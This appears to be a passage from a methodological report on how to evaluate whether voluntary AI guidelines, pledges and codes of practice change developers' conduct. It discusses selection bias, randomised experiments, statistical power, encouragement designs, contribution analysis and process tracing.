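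Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that the selection problem was real but rejected von Stein's conclusion. A treaty can both screen countries and constrain them, they replied, so evidence that it screens doesn't show that it fails to constrain. They are right about this, because the potential-outcomes equation has separate terms for screening (the selection bias) and constraint (the effect). In the example above, each was 20 points. They also argued that von Stein's statistical model relied on strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors are distributed, and that selection explained little of the difference between her results and Simmons's. Both sides were studying much the same countries. Better data on measured factors won't settle an estimate that depends on assumptions about unmeasured ones.

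In the robots.txt figures, crawlers whose operators had promised to obey the file did so more often than the rest, but here too the operators may have promised only what they were already doing. Such promises still help website owners decide which crawlers to trust, but they are not evidence that asking for promises makes crawlers behave better.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that countries often comply with treaties because they write treaties that require little more than they would do anyway. Similarly, an AI pledge that every signatory fulfils within a month may have required nothing new.

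### Before and after the investors called

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* gives a simple before-and-after count. The Alliance ranks large companies on social goals. Of the 100 digital companies in its first benchmark, 14 had published AI principles, and by the second benchmark 15 had. At the start of 2022, investors formed a coalition to press companies for a commitment to ethical AI. The number of companies with published principles has since risen to 29.

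The Alliance compares the companies only with themselves at an earlier date, so it can't show how much of the rise from one new company to fourteen was due to the investors, though they may well deserve some credit. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the EU was drafting its AI Act throughout. Any large technology company might have written some principles at that point without a shareholder asking. The Alliance is more careful in its text than in its title, and writes that the progress coincided with the investors' work.

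The 100 companies that the Alliance added to its benchmark later make a weak comparison group. The Alliance now covers 200 digital companies, of which 44 have principles, so 15 of the added companies have them. But it gives no earlier count for these companies, and they are presumably different sorts of company from the first 100. The investors' own records would provide a better comparison. If the investors wrote to some companies in 2022 and to others in 2024, the second group could serve as a comparison for those two years, provided that the investors didn't begin with the companies most likely to agree.

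Even a clean estimate would only measure an output. Fourteen more companies have published a document, but that count doesn't show whether any of them builds or sells AI differently.

### Three signatories out of six

Besides selection bias, chance alone can produce a large gap between signatories and other companies when there are only a handful of them. A permutation test measures how easily this happens. Suppose three of six developers sign, and their scores then change by +14, +12 and +10, while the others' scores change by +9, +6 and +3. The signatories gained 6 points more on average. If signing had no effect, the six changes would have been the same whichever three companies had signed. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, and only the actual one gives a gap as large as 6 points. The one-sided p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if signing does nothing,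 is therefore 1/20, or 0.05.

The p-value could not be lower than 1/20 even if the signatories had each gained 90 points. An ordinary result would give a much higher p-value. If the companies that gained 10 and 6 points swapped places, so that the signatories were those with gains of 14, 12 and 6, four of the 20 arrangements would give a result at least as strong, for a p-value of 0.20.

| Companies | Signatories | Possible arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value |
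|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

An evaluation of the 2026 White House accord that covers only its six signatories is in the top row. Scoring the companies every month instead of every year wouldn't help much, because the decision to sign is made by company, not by month. The test also assumes that each arrangement was equally likely, which is true only if companies signed at random, so a low p-value doesn't remove selection bias.

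### Signatories and refusers of the EU code

The EU code of practice looks like the best opportunity so far to compare companies that signed a guideline with companies that didn't, because both groups include prominent companies. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation. Most Chinese developers haven't signed either, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

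But companies that refused to sign the code still have to meet the same legal duties under the AI Act, so they are not an untreated group. Those duties became enforceable for AI models on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Three weeks later the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, says the office expects a company either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. Comparing signatories with refusers can therefore only show what signing adds to the law, which may be close to nothing even if the code has influenced both groups.

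Companies also had mixed reasons to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) mention a similar benefit in a Mexican programme, where firms certified as "clean" could delay inspections. Such benefits attract companies that already comply, because signing requires little change from them, but also companies that expect trouble with the regulator. As with Responsible Care, the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

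The 2025 transparency index shows how large the gap between signatories and non-signatories was before the code could have had much effect. Its eight signatories, counting xAI, which signed in part, scored 11.2 points more on average than its five non-signatories. Wan and colleagues say the code did not influence these scores, because the underlying reports date from May and June 2025 and the code came out in July. (Companies could still correct their drafts that autumn, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped write the code.) So nearly all of the 11.2 points must be selection bias or chance. Chance alone could explain the gap, since dividing the 13 companies at random into groups of eight and five would give the larger group a lead that big about one time in five. Without IBM, which scored 95, the gap is about 4 points.

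Subtracting earlier scores doesn't fix the comparison. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell between 2024 and 2025. The five that later signed the code lost 12.8 points on average, while the sixth, Meta, lost 29. Difference-in-differences would therefore show the code raising signatories' scores by 16 points before it was even published. The changed indicators may explain some of that gap, but it casts doubt on the parallel trends assumption.

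Another difference between the groups is that four of the five non-signatories let anyone download the weights of their main model, while only one of the eight signatories did. In the index, developers that allowed this scored higher on average than the rest.

Membership of the groups also changes. An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's list includes Accexible, but the September 2026 copy does not. By then the list had 21 full signatories plus xAI. An evaluator should fix the groups on the first day and keep any company that leaves in its original group. Otherwise, companies that found the code too hard will drop out of the signatories' average. Since September 2026, the refusers have also had their own pledge, the American accord. Meta and xAI both signed it, so any improvement in Meta's safety testing from then on could be due to the accord.

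This comparison isn't good enough to show whether the code has changed how companies build AI. It could support a narrower study of the year between the code's publication and the start of enforcement, when signatories had made a promise and the regulator couldn't yet punish anyone. The study should look at practices that a company might avoid by not signing. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to one, the code's requirement for independent external evaluations wherever signatories can find qualified assessors. Meta is the only large Western developer that refused outright to sign, so even a large difference between it and the signatories would be weak evidence by itself.

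xAI may be more informative than Meta. It signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the Commission says it must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. An evaluator could ask whether xAI's safety practices improved more than its copyright practices, and whether the difference was larger than at companies that signed all three chapters. This would cancel out anything that affects xAI as a whole, such as a change of management. It wouldn't cancel out the possibility that xAI signed the safety chapter because that was the one it already meant to follow.

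## Experiments that assign guidelines at random

Responsible Care, the 33/50 programme and the EU code all let companies decide whether to take part, so evaluators have to estimate what the participants would have done otherwise. Assigning a guideline at random avoids this problem because companies' own plans can't influence which group they land in. Companies like Ashdown and companies like Dunmore end up in both groups in similar proportions, as do companies that differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Average conduct without the guideline, Y₀, is therefore the same in both groups apart from chance. Selection bias is zero on average, and the difference in average conduct between the groups estimates the guideline's effect.

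Groups assigned at random can still differ by chance. If half of 200 companies would let outsiders test their models even without the guideline, and the 200 are split at random into two equal groups, the share of such companies could easily differ by 7 percentage points between the groups. Unlike selection bias, this error shrinks as the groups grow, and an evaluator can calculate how large it is likely to be.

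Nobody will decide at random whether OpenAI signs an accord. Experimenters can randomise companies when there are many of them, as economists did in a study of factories' auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For guidelines on software and AI, experimenters have mostly randomised individual developers.

### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, says its code of ethics gives people a basis for ethical decisions. The code is a voluntary guideline for people who build software, though it is not specifically about AI. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the ACM's claim in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

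The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional American developers with at least five years' experience. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. A randomly chosen 78 read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The other 90, the control group, read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

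Everyone then answered the same 11 scenarios, each with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. Seven scenarios came from questions that programmers posted on an online forum, on subjects such as reporting a problem, collecting users' data and being honest with customers. In one, a developer could copy work data onto a personal drive to continue at home, or stay late at the office. The researchers adapted the other four from an older study of business students. One of these resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software reduced cars' emissions when it detected an official test. The researchers chose the 11 from a list of 21, favouring scenarios on which a pilot group had disagreed, because people don't need a code to make an obvious choice.

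For each scenario, they used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher. If the code had no effect, running 11 tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would still produce at least one false alarm about 43% of the time. They therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

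The code group and the control group did not differ significantly in any scenario, among students or professionals. For example, 33% of the code group and 31% of the control group said they would write the cheating software. According to website records, two students had barely looked at the code, but leaving them out did not change the findings.

After the scenarios, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of infamous cases may work better than a code of ethics.

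This is much weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the researchers did not decide at random who knew the story. Students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. Mentioning the story is also a poor measure of knowing it. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned it, but most had probably heard of it, since the scandal had cost Volkswagen $30 billion. Even so, 40% of the professionals said they would write the software.

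### How small an effect the experiment could detect

McNamara and colleagues say only that they found no evidence that the code influences decisions. The title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), makes a stronger claim, and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts the experiment as support for the view that guidelines alone do not affect decisions. Whether the experiment supports that view depends on how small an effect it could have detected.

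Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the smallest effect that meets this standard is the minimum detectable effect. Suppose there are *n* people in each of two groups, and a share *p* of them would choose a certain answer without the guideline. Then, approximately:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

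The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 168 participants would make two groups of 84. If half of them would choose the answer anyway:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 84) = 2.8 × 0.077 = 0.216

The experiment could therefore reliably detect the code's influence on a scenario only if the code changed the decisions of about 22 people in every 100. In practice it was less sensitive, because the researchers tested students and professionals separately. By the same formula, the smallest detectable change was about 27 percentage points for professionals and 35 for students, and the correction for 11 tests raises both figures.

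If the code shifted decisions by 10 percentage points, two groups of 84 would detect the effect only about one time in four. Detecting it reliably takes about 390 people per group, and detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. Even a 5-point effect would be worth having, because showing someone a code costs almost nothing.

With students and professionals combined, the two groups' answers differed by 14 points on reporting a problem and on collecting users' data. With 11 scenarios compared, differences of that size could be real or could easily be chance, and the experiment can't show which. Its results do make very large effects unlikely.

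A different analysis could have detected smaller effects with the same participants. If the researchers had decided in advance which answer to each scenario followed the code, they could have given every participant a score out of 11. Averaging over many answers removes much of the noise. If each person's answers were unrelated to each other, groups of 84 could detect an average shift of about 6.5 percentage points. Real answers are probably related, so the smallest detectable shift would be somewhat larger.

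The experiment by McNamara and colleagues has other limitations that more participants would not fix. It measured what people said they would do, and nobody had a deadline, a manager or a job to lose. In a real job, a code might matter less, because following it can delay a launch, or more, because a manager might enforce it. The participants saw the code only once, so the experiment tells us little about companies that train their staff on a code every year. The control group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding the code's text to that message. And 63 of the 168 participants already knew that the ACM had a code, so for some of them the experiment tested only the effect of a reminder.

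### Noticing a problem in the first place

Participants who are asked how they would handle a dilemma in a scenario already know that there is one. A guideline might help mainly at an earlier stage, when a developer has to notice a problem in ordinary work.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine-learning engineers, most of whom worked in industry, to think aloud while planning a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops. She gave them a sample of photographs that were mostly of white men. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, a standard document that describes where a dataset came from and its weaknesses. Seven of those 11 raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet.

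The groups are very small, and chance alone would produce a lead at least this large about 15% of the time. By the time Boyd had asked directly about ethical or legal issues in interviews afterwards, 22 of the 23 participants had named one. An experimenter who had asked only that question would have found almost no difference between the groups, and the ACM scenarios resemble that question more than they resemble Boyd's task.

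Other experimenters have put the guidance into the software that people use to build models. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, gave non-experts ten minutes to build a model that predicts which mortgage applications succeed. Half saw a warning if they included race, gender or ethnicity, and then a chart of how the model treated different groups. This half used 1.12 of these three features on average, compared with 2.35 in the other half. Among applicants who should have been approved, the largest gap in their models' approval rates between demographic groups was 5 percentage points, compared with 14 in the other half's models.

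This result is somewhat uncertain because the researchers excluded 14 of their 48 recruits after assigning them to groups, for failing attention checks or ignoring instructions. If the warnings affected who was excluded, the remaining 34 no longer form two comparable groups. Participants who saw the warnings rated their own models as slightly less morally acceptable (3.05 against 3.60 on a seven-point scale), although the models were fairer. This difference in ratings could be due to chance, but an evaluator who had only surveyed the participants might have concluded that the warnings did harm.

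*JupyterLab in Retrograde* describes a similar trial with 51 data scientists who built loan models. Notifications about fairness appeared throughout the work, only at the end, or never. The notifications led participants to avoid using protected characteristics such as race as predictors, and to reduce differences in model performance between groups.

These warnings worked, perhaps because they appeared at the moment of choice, while reading a code beforehand had no visible effect. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in participants, tasks and outcome measures.

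### Advice that engineers did not follow

The largest of these experiments measured finished work. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicts people's maths scores from details on a job application. Most were taking a university boot camp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

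- The control group got training data that did not fairly represent the population.
- A second group got representative data.
- A third group got the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth group got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for such flaws.

The researchers then ran the algorithms on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew. The reminder made the predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing random scatter. Although the reminder was about bias, the tendency to be wrong in the same direction, it did little to reduce that bias. Representative data did reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper also reduced it, but most did not follow the advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

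This is probably the most useful result of the group for people who write guidelines. Nearly all AI guidelines are reminders or advice, and here the reminder changed the work without fixing the problem it described, while the advice helped only the few who used it. However, one graded assignment may not show how engineers behave over a career, and engineers with a colleague to explain the paper might have done better.

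Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, watched 12 experienced data scientists at work and counted how many of 12 responsible practices each used, such as checking a model's errors for different groups. All 12 first did a task with no intervention. For a second task, six read a short account of discrimination in lending or a similar problem, and their average rose from 2.8 practices to 5.7. The other six got a software toolkit for checking fairness, and their average rose from 3.7 to 8.2.

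Only the choice between story and toolkit was random. Both groups may have improved partly because it was their second task, so the experiment can't show how much of either rise came from the intervention. The two rises can still be compared, and they were 2.8 practices with the story and 4.5 with the toolkit. Of the 924 ways to divide 12 people into two groups of six, 47 would favour the toolkit by at least this much, for a one-sided p-value of 0.05. The toolkit also had a scoring advantage because running it counts as one of the 12 practices.

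Experiments like these are unusual. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools, including checklists, workshop guides and documentation templates. Most focused on ease of use. Only four directly discussed whether a tool was effective, and those relied on methods such as pilot workshops. Berman and colleagues also point out that evaluators usually study one person working alone, whereas in a company that person needs a manager's support to act on the results.

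Small trials would be more useful if researchers could combine them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for designing and reporting trials that measure how much AI helps its users. Researchers who test the effects of AI guidelines could also adopt many of these.

### Fuller documentation on Hugging Face

Many AI guidelines ask developers to document their models. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, encourages them to publish model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more detailed cards affect how often models are downloaded. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare these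 models' weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models they left alone, for three weeks before and after the new cards were added.

The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), with no significant change in the comparison group.

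Small numbers explain the difference between the two batches better than the Thanksgiving holiday does. Liang and colleagues suggest the holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell on 24 November 2022, within the three weeks after both batches, so it could have affected both. They call for larger randomised studies.

Even a clear result would not show that documentation guidelines change developers' conduct, because the researchers wrote the cards and the developers did nothing differently. The outcome was downloads, which measure demand for a model but not whether users read the warnings about its limitations or avoided a harmful use because of them.

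The study does show how misleading it can be to simply compare models with and without cards. Fewer than half of the models on the platform had a card, but those that did received 90.5% of all downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) finds similar associations between documentation and popularity across 66,909 models, and recommends that cards include working code and links to papers. Some of the association probably arises because developers with large audiences have more reason to write good cards. When Liang and colleagues added cards themselves, downloads rose by somewhere between nothing and 29%.

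### Randomising help instead of the guideline

Most AI guidelines are public, so an evaluator can't withhold them from a control group. But she can use an encouragement design, where she chooses at random who gets a workshop, a free adviser or other help with adopting a guideline.

Suppose a government publishes a guideline for deployers and offers free help to a random half of the companies on a list. A year later, the results are:

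| | Offered help | Not offered help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the guideline | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Follow good practice | 44% | 40% | 4 points |

For companies that adopted the guidelines because of the help, the effect of adoption is the second difference divided by the first: 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

Out of every 1,000 companies, 100 would adopt the guideline with or without an offer of help, 700 would not adopt it either way, and 200 would adopt it only if offered help. If help affects practice only by leading companies to adopt the guideline, the offer doesn't change the behaviour of the 100 or the 700. The 40 extra companies that follow good practice when help is offered (440 instead of 400) must therefore all be among the 200, and make up 20% of that group.

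This is the instrumental variables method that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used for chemical plants. They had to argue that political pressure on one plant was unrelated to pollution at another. Here a lottery decides who gets the offer, so researchers don't have to argue that the two groups started out alike.

The lottery doesn't guarantee that help changes practice only through adoption, so that assumption needs a separate argument. An adviser might teach a company to test its AI system properly even if the company never adopts the guideline. If the visits alone raised good practice by 2 points, only the other 2 points would be due to adoption, and adoption's effect would be 2 ÷ 20, or 10 points. Each point of direct influence makes the original estimate 5 points too high. An evaluator can reduce this risk by offering help only with the adoption process itself, such as the paperwork. But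 weaker help persuades fewer companies, and dividing by a smaller increase in adoption makes any remaining error larger.

The calculation also assumes that the offer doesn't discourage any company from adopting the guidelines, and that companies with an adviser don't pass the advice on to companies without one. It also depends on how the evaluator measures good practice. If she asks the companies, those that met an adviser may give better answers because they know what to say, even if their practice is no better.

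The 20 points apply only to companies that adopted the guideline because of the help. The guideline may do less for companies that would have adopted it anyway, which perhaps already had good practices, and it may do more or less for those that refused. But the persuaded companies are the relevant ones for a government deciding whether to pay for more help.

The main drawback is the number of companies needed. If every company in one group adopted the guideline and none in the other did, about 100 per group would be enough to detect a 20-point effect on behaviour. When help changes adoption by only 20 points, the same effect produces a difference of 4 points between the groups, and detecting that takes about 2,400 companies per group, roughly 25 times as many.

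That rules out the design for frontier developers but not for deployers. The Australian government, for example, could offer help with its *Guidance for AI Adoption* to a random selection of the many businesses that use AI. Hugging Face could run a cheaper trial by sending randomly selected developers a template and an offer to help with the limitations section of their model cards. Only 17% of the cards studied by Liang and colleagues included that section. Model cards on the site are public, so researchers could measure the outcome without asking anyone. They would need to randomise by account instead of by model, because a developer who learns to fill in the section for one model may do so for all of them.

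## Tracing causes when only a few companies matter

With thousands of deployers, evaluators could measure a guideline's effect by offering help to a random subset. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and with groups that small, even a perfect result barely reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance. *Addressing attribution of cause and effect in small n impact evaluations* (White and Phillips, 2012) reviews what evaluators can do instead.

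An evaluation is "small n" when too few units receive the intervention, or go without it, for a statistical comparison. A unit is a participant as a whole, so OpenAI, which signed the 2026 accord as a company, counts as one case even though it has thousands of employees. Statistical comparison is also difficult when the cases differ greatly. Nvidia is mainly a chip maker and Anthropic builds models, so the accord's average effect across the two would not describe its effect on either company.

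The evaluator then has to stop comparing companies and work out how the change came about inside each one.

### Attribution and contribution

Evaluators can try to measure how much of a change was due to the guideline (attribution) or judge whether the guideline was a necessary part of what produced the change (contribution). John Mayne, who first published his method of contribution analysis in 1999, distinguished the two in *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a guide from the agricultural research initiative ILAC. He thought evaluators often can't measure attribution because too many things influence the result, but can usually say whether it is reasonable to conclude that a programme made a difference.

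A pledge can be a necessary part of the combination of factors that changes a company's behaviour, even if it isn't sufficient by itself and something else could have taken its place. Suppose a company's head of security wants outside testers and needs a reason that her managers will accept. Either a public pledge or a demand from a large customer would do, but neither would achieve anything without her. If there is a pledge but no such demand, the pledge is a necessary part of the combination that produces the change. Mayne (2012), in *Making causal claims*, calls this a contributory cause. The idea is close to that of the philosopher Mackie, whose *Causes and Conditions* (1965) denied that a cause has to be both necessary and sufficient for its effect.

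If the customer's demand arrives in the same month as the pledge, the pledge is still part of a combination of causes that would have been enough to get the testers in. But the company would have let them in without the pledge, so the guideline has no effect. An evaluator could correctly report that the pledge contributed and still mislead a government that is deciding whether to negotiate another one.

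Evaluators disagree about how much it matters whether a change would have happened anyway. *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (Palenberg, 2023) traces how Mayne's views changed on whether contribution analysis could, or should, answer such counterfactual questions. For voluntary guidelines, the method should at least try, by checking whether another combination of causes was already enough to produce the change without the guidelines.

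In Mayne's six-step procedure, the evaluator states the causal question, draws up a theory of change with its risks, gathers existing evidence, assembles a "contribution story", looks for new evidence where the story is weak, and revises it. The evaluator may infer a contribution if the theory is plausible, the planned activities took place, the expected chain of results followed, and other influences have been accounted for. At the lightest level of analysis, Mayne accepts proof that the outputs were delivered as sufficient. For example, if nurses gave the vaccinations, earlier research justifies assuming immunity. No comparable research shows that companies which sign AI pledges go on to keep them, so a signed pledge isn't enough to show that the later results followed.

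The condition about other influences is the weak point. Mayne considered primary research on them unrealistic and asked only for reasonable efforts to collect available information and opinions. That is too little for an AI pledge, because other influences may explain all of the change in companies' behaviour.

### Process tracing

Process tracing, which grew out of the analysis of historical events, deals with rival explanations more strictly. The steps, as White and Phillips describe them, are roughly these:

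1. State exactly which change needs explaining.
2. List the possible explanations, and describe the rivals in as much detail as the programme's own theory of change.
3. For each explanation, work out what it would have left behind if it were true, and what the evaluator would see if it were false.
4. Collect the evidence and put it in date order, since a cause can't come after its effect.
5. Test each explanation against the evidence.

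Oxfam used the method on its Fair Play for Africa campaign, which aimed to get African civil society groups to work together on health care. Its evaluators considered whether any improvement came from Oxfam's campaign, other groups, or both. They concluded that the campaign had helped, but in some countries much of the work had been done earlier. In Malawi, for example, the Medicines for All campaign had already brought the groups together.

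Evidence varies in how much it matters, and the political scientist Andrew Bennett sorts it into four tests. The table applies these tests to the claim that a pledge changed a company's conduct.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The company's press release mentions the pledge |
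| Hoop | The claim survives | The claim is ruled out | Whoever ordered the change knew about the pledge |
| Smoking gun | The claim is confirmed | Slightly less likely | A manager reverses a refusal and gives the pledge as the only reason |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is confirmed and its rivals are ruled out | The claim is ruled out | Full minutes of the decision show that the pledge settled it |

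Passing a hoop test is necessary for an explanation to survive, and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient to accept it. Here "necessary" and "sufficient" describe the evidence, but Mayne uses "necessary" to describe the cause when he calls a guideline a necessary part of a combination. A report that mixes up the two uses will be hard to follow.

Evidence rarely fits neatly into one of the four rows. A manager may only vaguely know about a pledge, or may give it as one reason among several. Probabilities handle these cases better than the rows do.

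### One memo and Bayes' rule

Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, combine the two methods and judge each piece of evidence by how likely they would be to find it if the explanation is true and if it is false. They then use Bayes' rule to update their confidence in the explanation.

Suppose an evaluator starts with a confidence of 0.30 that a guideline mattered at a certain company. She then finds an internal memo that cites it. She had judged that she would find such a memo with probability 0.6 if the guideline mattered and 0.1 if it didn't. Then:

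confidence after the memo = (0.30 × 0.6) ÷ (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72

Among 100 such companies, the guideline would have mattered at 30, and 18 of those would have a memo. Seven of the other 70 would have one too. So the guideline would have mattered at 18 of the 25 companies with a memo, or 72%.

The same starting confidence of 0.30 leads to very different places with other evidence. The probabilities below are invented, like those for the memo.

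| What the evaluator finds | Probability if the guideline mattered | Probability if it didn't | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memo that cites the guideline | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| No memo, after a full search | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| No memo, after seeing a random tenth of the files | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| A manager who credits the guideline in an interview | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| A manager who admits that it made no difference | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

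The manager's praise is very weak evidence because he would probably have offered it anyway. Befani and Mayne make the same point about anyone with a stake in a project. The manager's admission is much stronger evidence because it goes against his interest.

The most doubtful number in the calculation is the 0.1, because staff who want money often quote whatever supports the request, including a pledge that has nothing to do with the decision. If the chance of finding a memo at a company where the guideline didn't matter is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the memo raises confidence only to 0.46. An evaluator should therefore publish a range of results and explain her choice of numbers. She should also avoid counting evidence twice. A second, independent memo with the same probabilities would raise confidence from 0.72 to 0.94, but a memo that copies the first adds nothing.

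### A bounty for flaws in AI models

The fourth of the 2023 White House commitments was about rewarding outsiders who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* splits it into two indicators: whether a company has set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether it has included AI systems in its existing bounties.

The commitment probably did not prompt Google's and OpenAI's bounties, which were already running when the companies signed. But OpenAI's was only three months old, so an evaluator would need to find out when officials first raised bounties with the company before ruling out the commitment as a cause.

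The second indicator is a better subject for process tracing. Imagine a developer, Elmsley, that has paid for reports of ordinary security flaws since 2018. It signed in July 2023, and in November 2023 it started paying for flaws in its AI model as well. Four explanations seem plausible:

| Explanation | What it should have left behind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment | A request for money after July that cites it; bounty terms that borrow its wording | Approval of the budget before the talks with the White House |
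| Market demand | Customers' security questionnaires that ask about AI flaws; sales staff at the meeting | No customer raised the subject until after the launch |
| Earlier plans | Draft terms or a job advertisement from before the talks | A refusal to fund the idea in early 2023 |
| Expected law | Legal advice on a bill that covers reports of flaws | No lawyer took part in the decision |

Suppose the evaluator finds February 2023 draft terms for a bounty programme that the finance director turned down for lack of money. In August the head of security asked again, writing that the company had now promised this in public, and the finance director agreed the next day. No customer asked about bounties until 2024, and the legal department's files for 2023 don't mention them.

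The commitment passes a hoop test, because both people knew about it, and the August exchange comes close to a smoking gun. But the earlier plan mattered too, because without draft terms ready to use, Elmsley might have taken a year to launch or done nothing. The plan and the commitment seem to have worked together, with the commitment supplying what was missing.

The commitment may also have changed only when the bounty opened. If customers would have persuaded the finance director in 2024 anyway, it brought the opening forward by some months. That could still matter, because outsiders might have reported a serious flaw in those months. The evaluator should check the 2024 budget requests to see whether the head of security planned to try again.

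Expected regulation is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from the commitment. The signatories intended to keep their promises until regulation on the same subjects took effect, so a manager could treat the pledge and the coming law as one thing. If the memo had mentioned both, the evaluator could conclude only that the two together were enough to cause the change.

### How companies respond to outside evaluations

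The same causal problem arises when outsiders test a model and report a danger, and the developer then changes something. In November 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings.

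They classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each came from a test of an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own public safety frameworks. They counted a company as having responded only if it had publicly documented a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly credited the finding.

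Of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no such response. The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

These figures are a poor measure of how often companies act, because they count a developer as not having responded if it fixed a flaw without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting anyone. Companies have a documented response to 14% of the findings. If they document every response this way, they acted on 14% of the findings. If they document half, they acted on 28%, and if they document one in five, on 70%. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closest, and *Frontier AI Auditing* says outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

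The 25 findings with a documented response are better evidence, but they don't prove that the evaluation caused the change. Crediting an outside tester makes a company look cooperative, and its own staff might already have found the same flaw. Changes in the last year of the study could also be responses to California's frontier AI act, SB 53, which had passed by then. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines the law's first year. Still, when a company names both the report and the specific fix, others can check its claim.

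Casper and colleagues claim only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that others can attribute and verify. Their numbers support that claim, but not the conclusion that companies ignore 86% of warnings or that outside evaluations don't work. A causal study could start from the 25 documented responses and a sample of the 154 other cases, and ask each developer for its record of the flaw, showing when staff first logged it, who decided what to do, and whether the fix came before or after the outside report.

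### Hindsight, interested witnesses and missing files

Process tracing usually begins when the evaluator already knows that the company signed and that its conduct changed, which makes it easy to build a convincing story connecting the two. White and Phillips note that people tend to see patterns in random numbers, and warn that an evaluator without a systematic plan may notice only the facts that fit her expectations.

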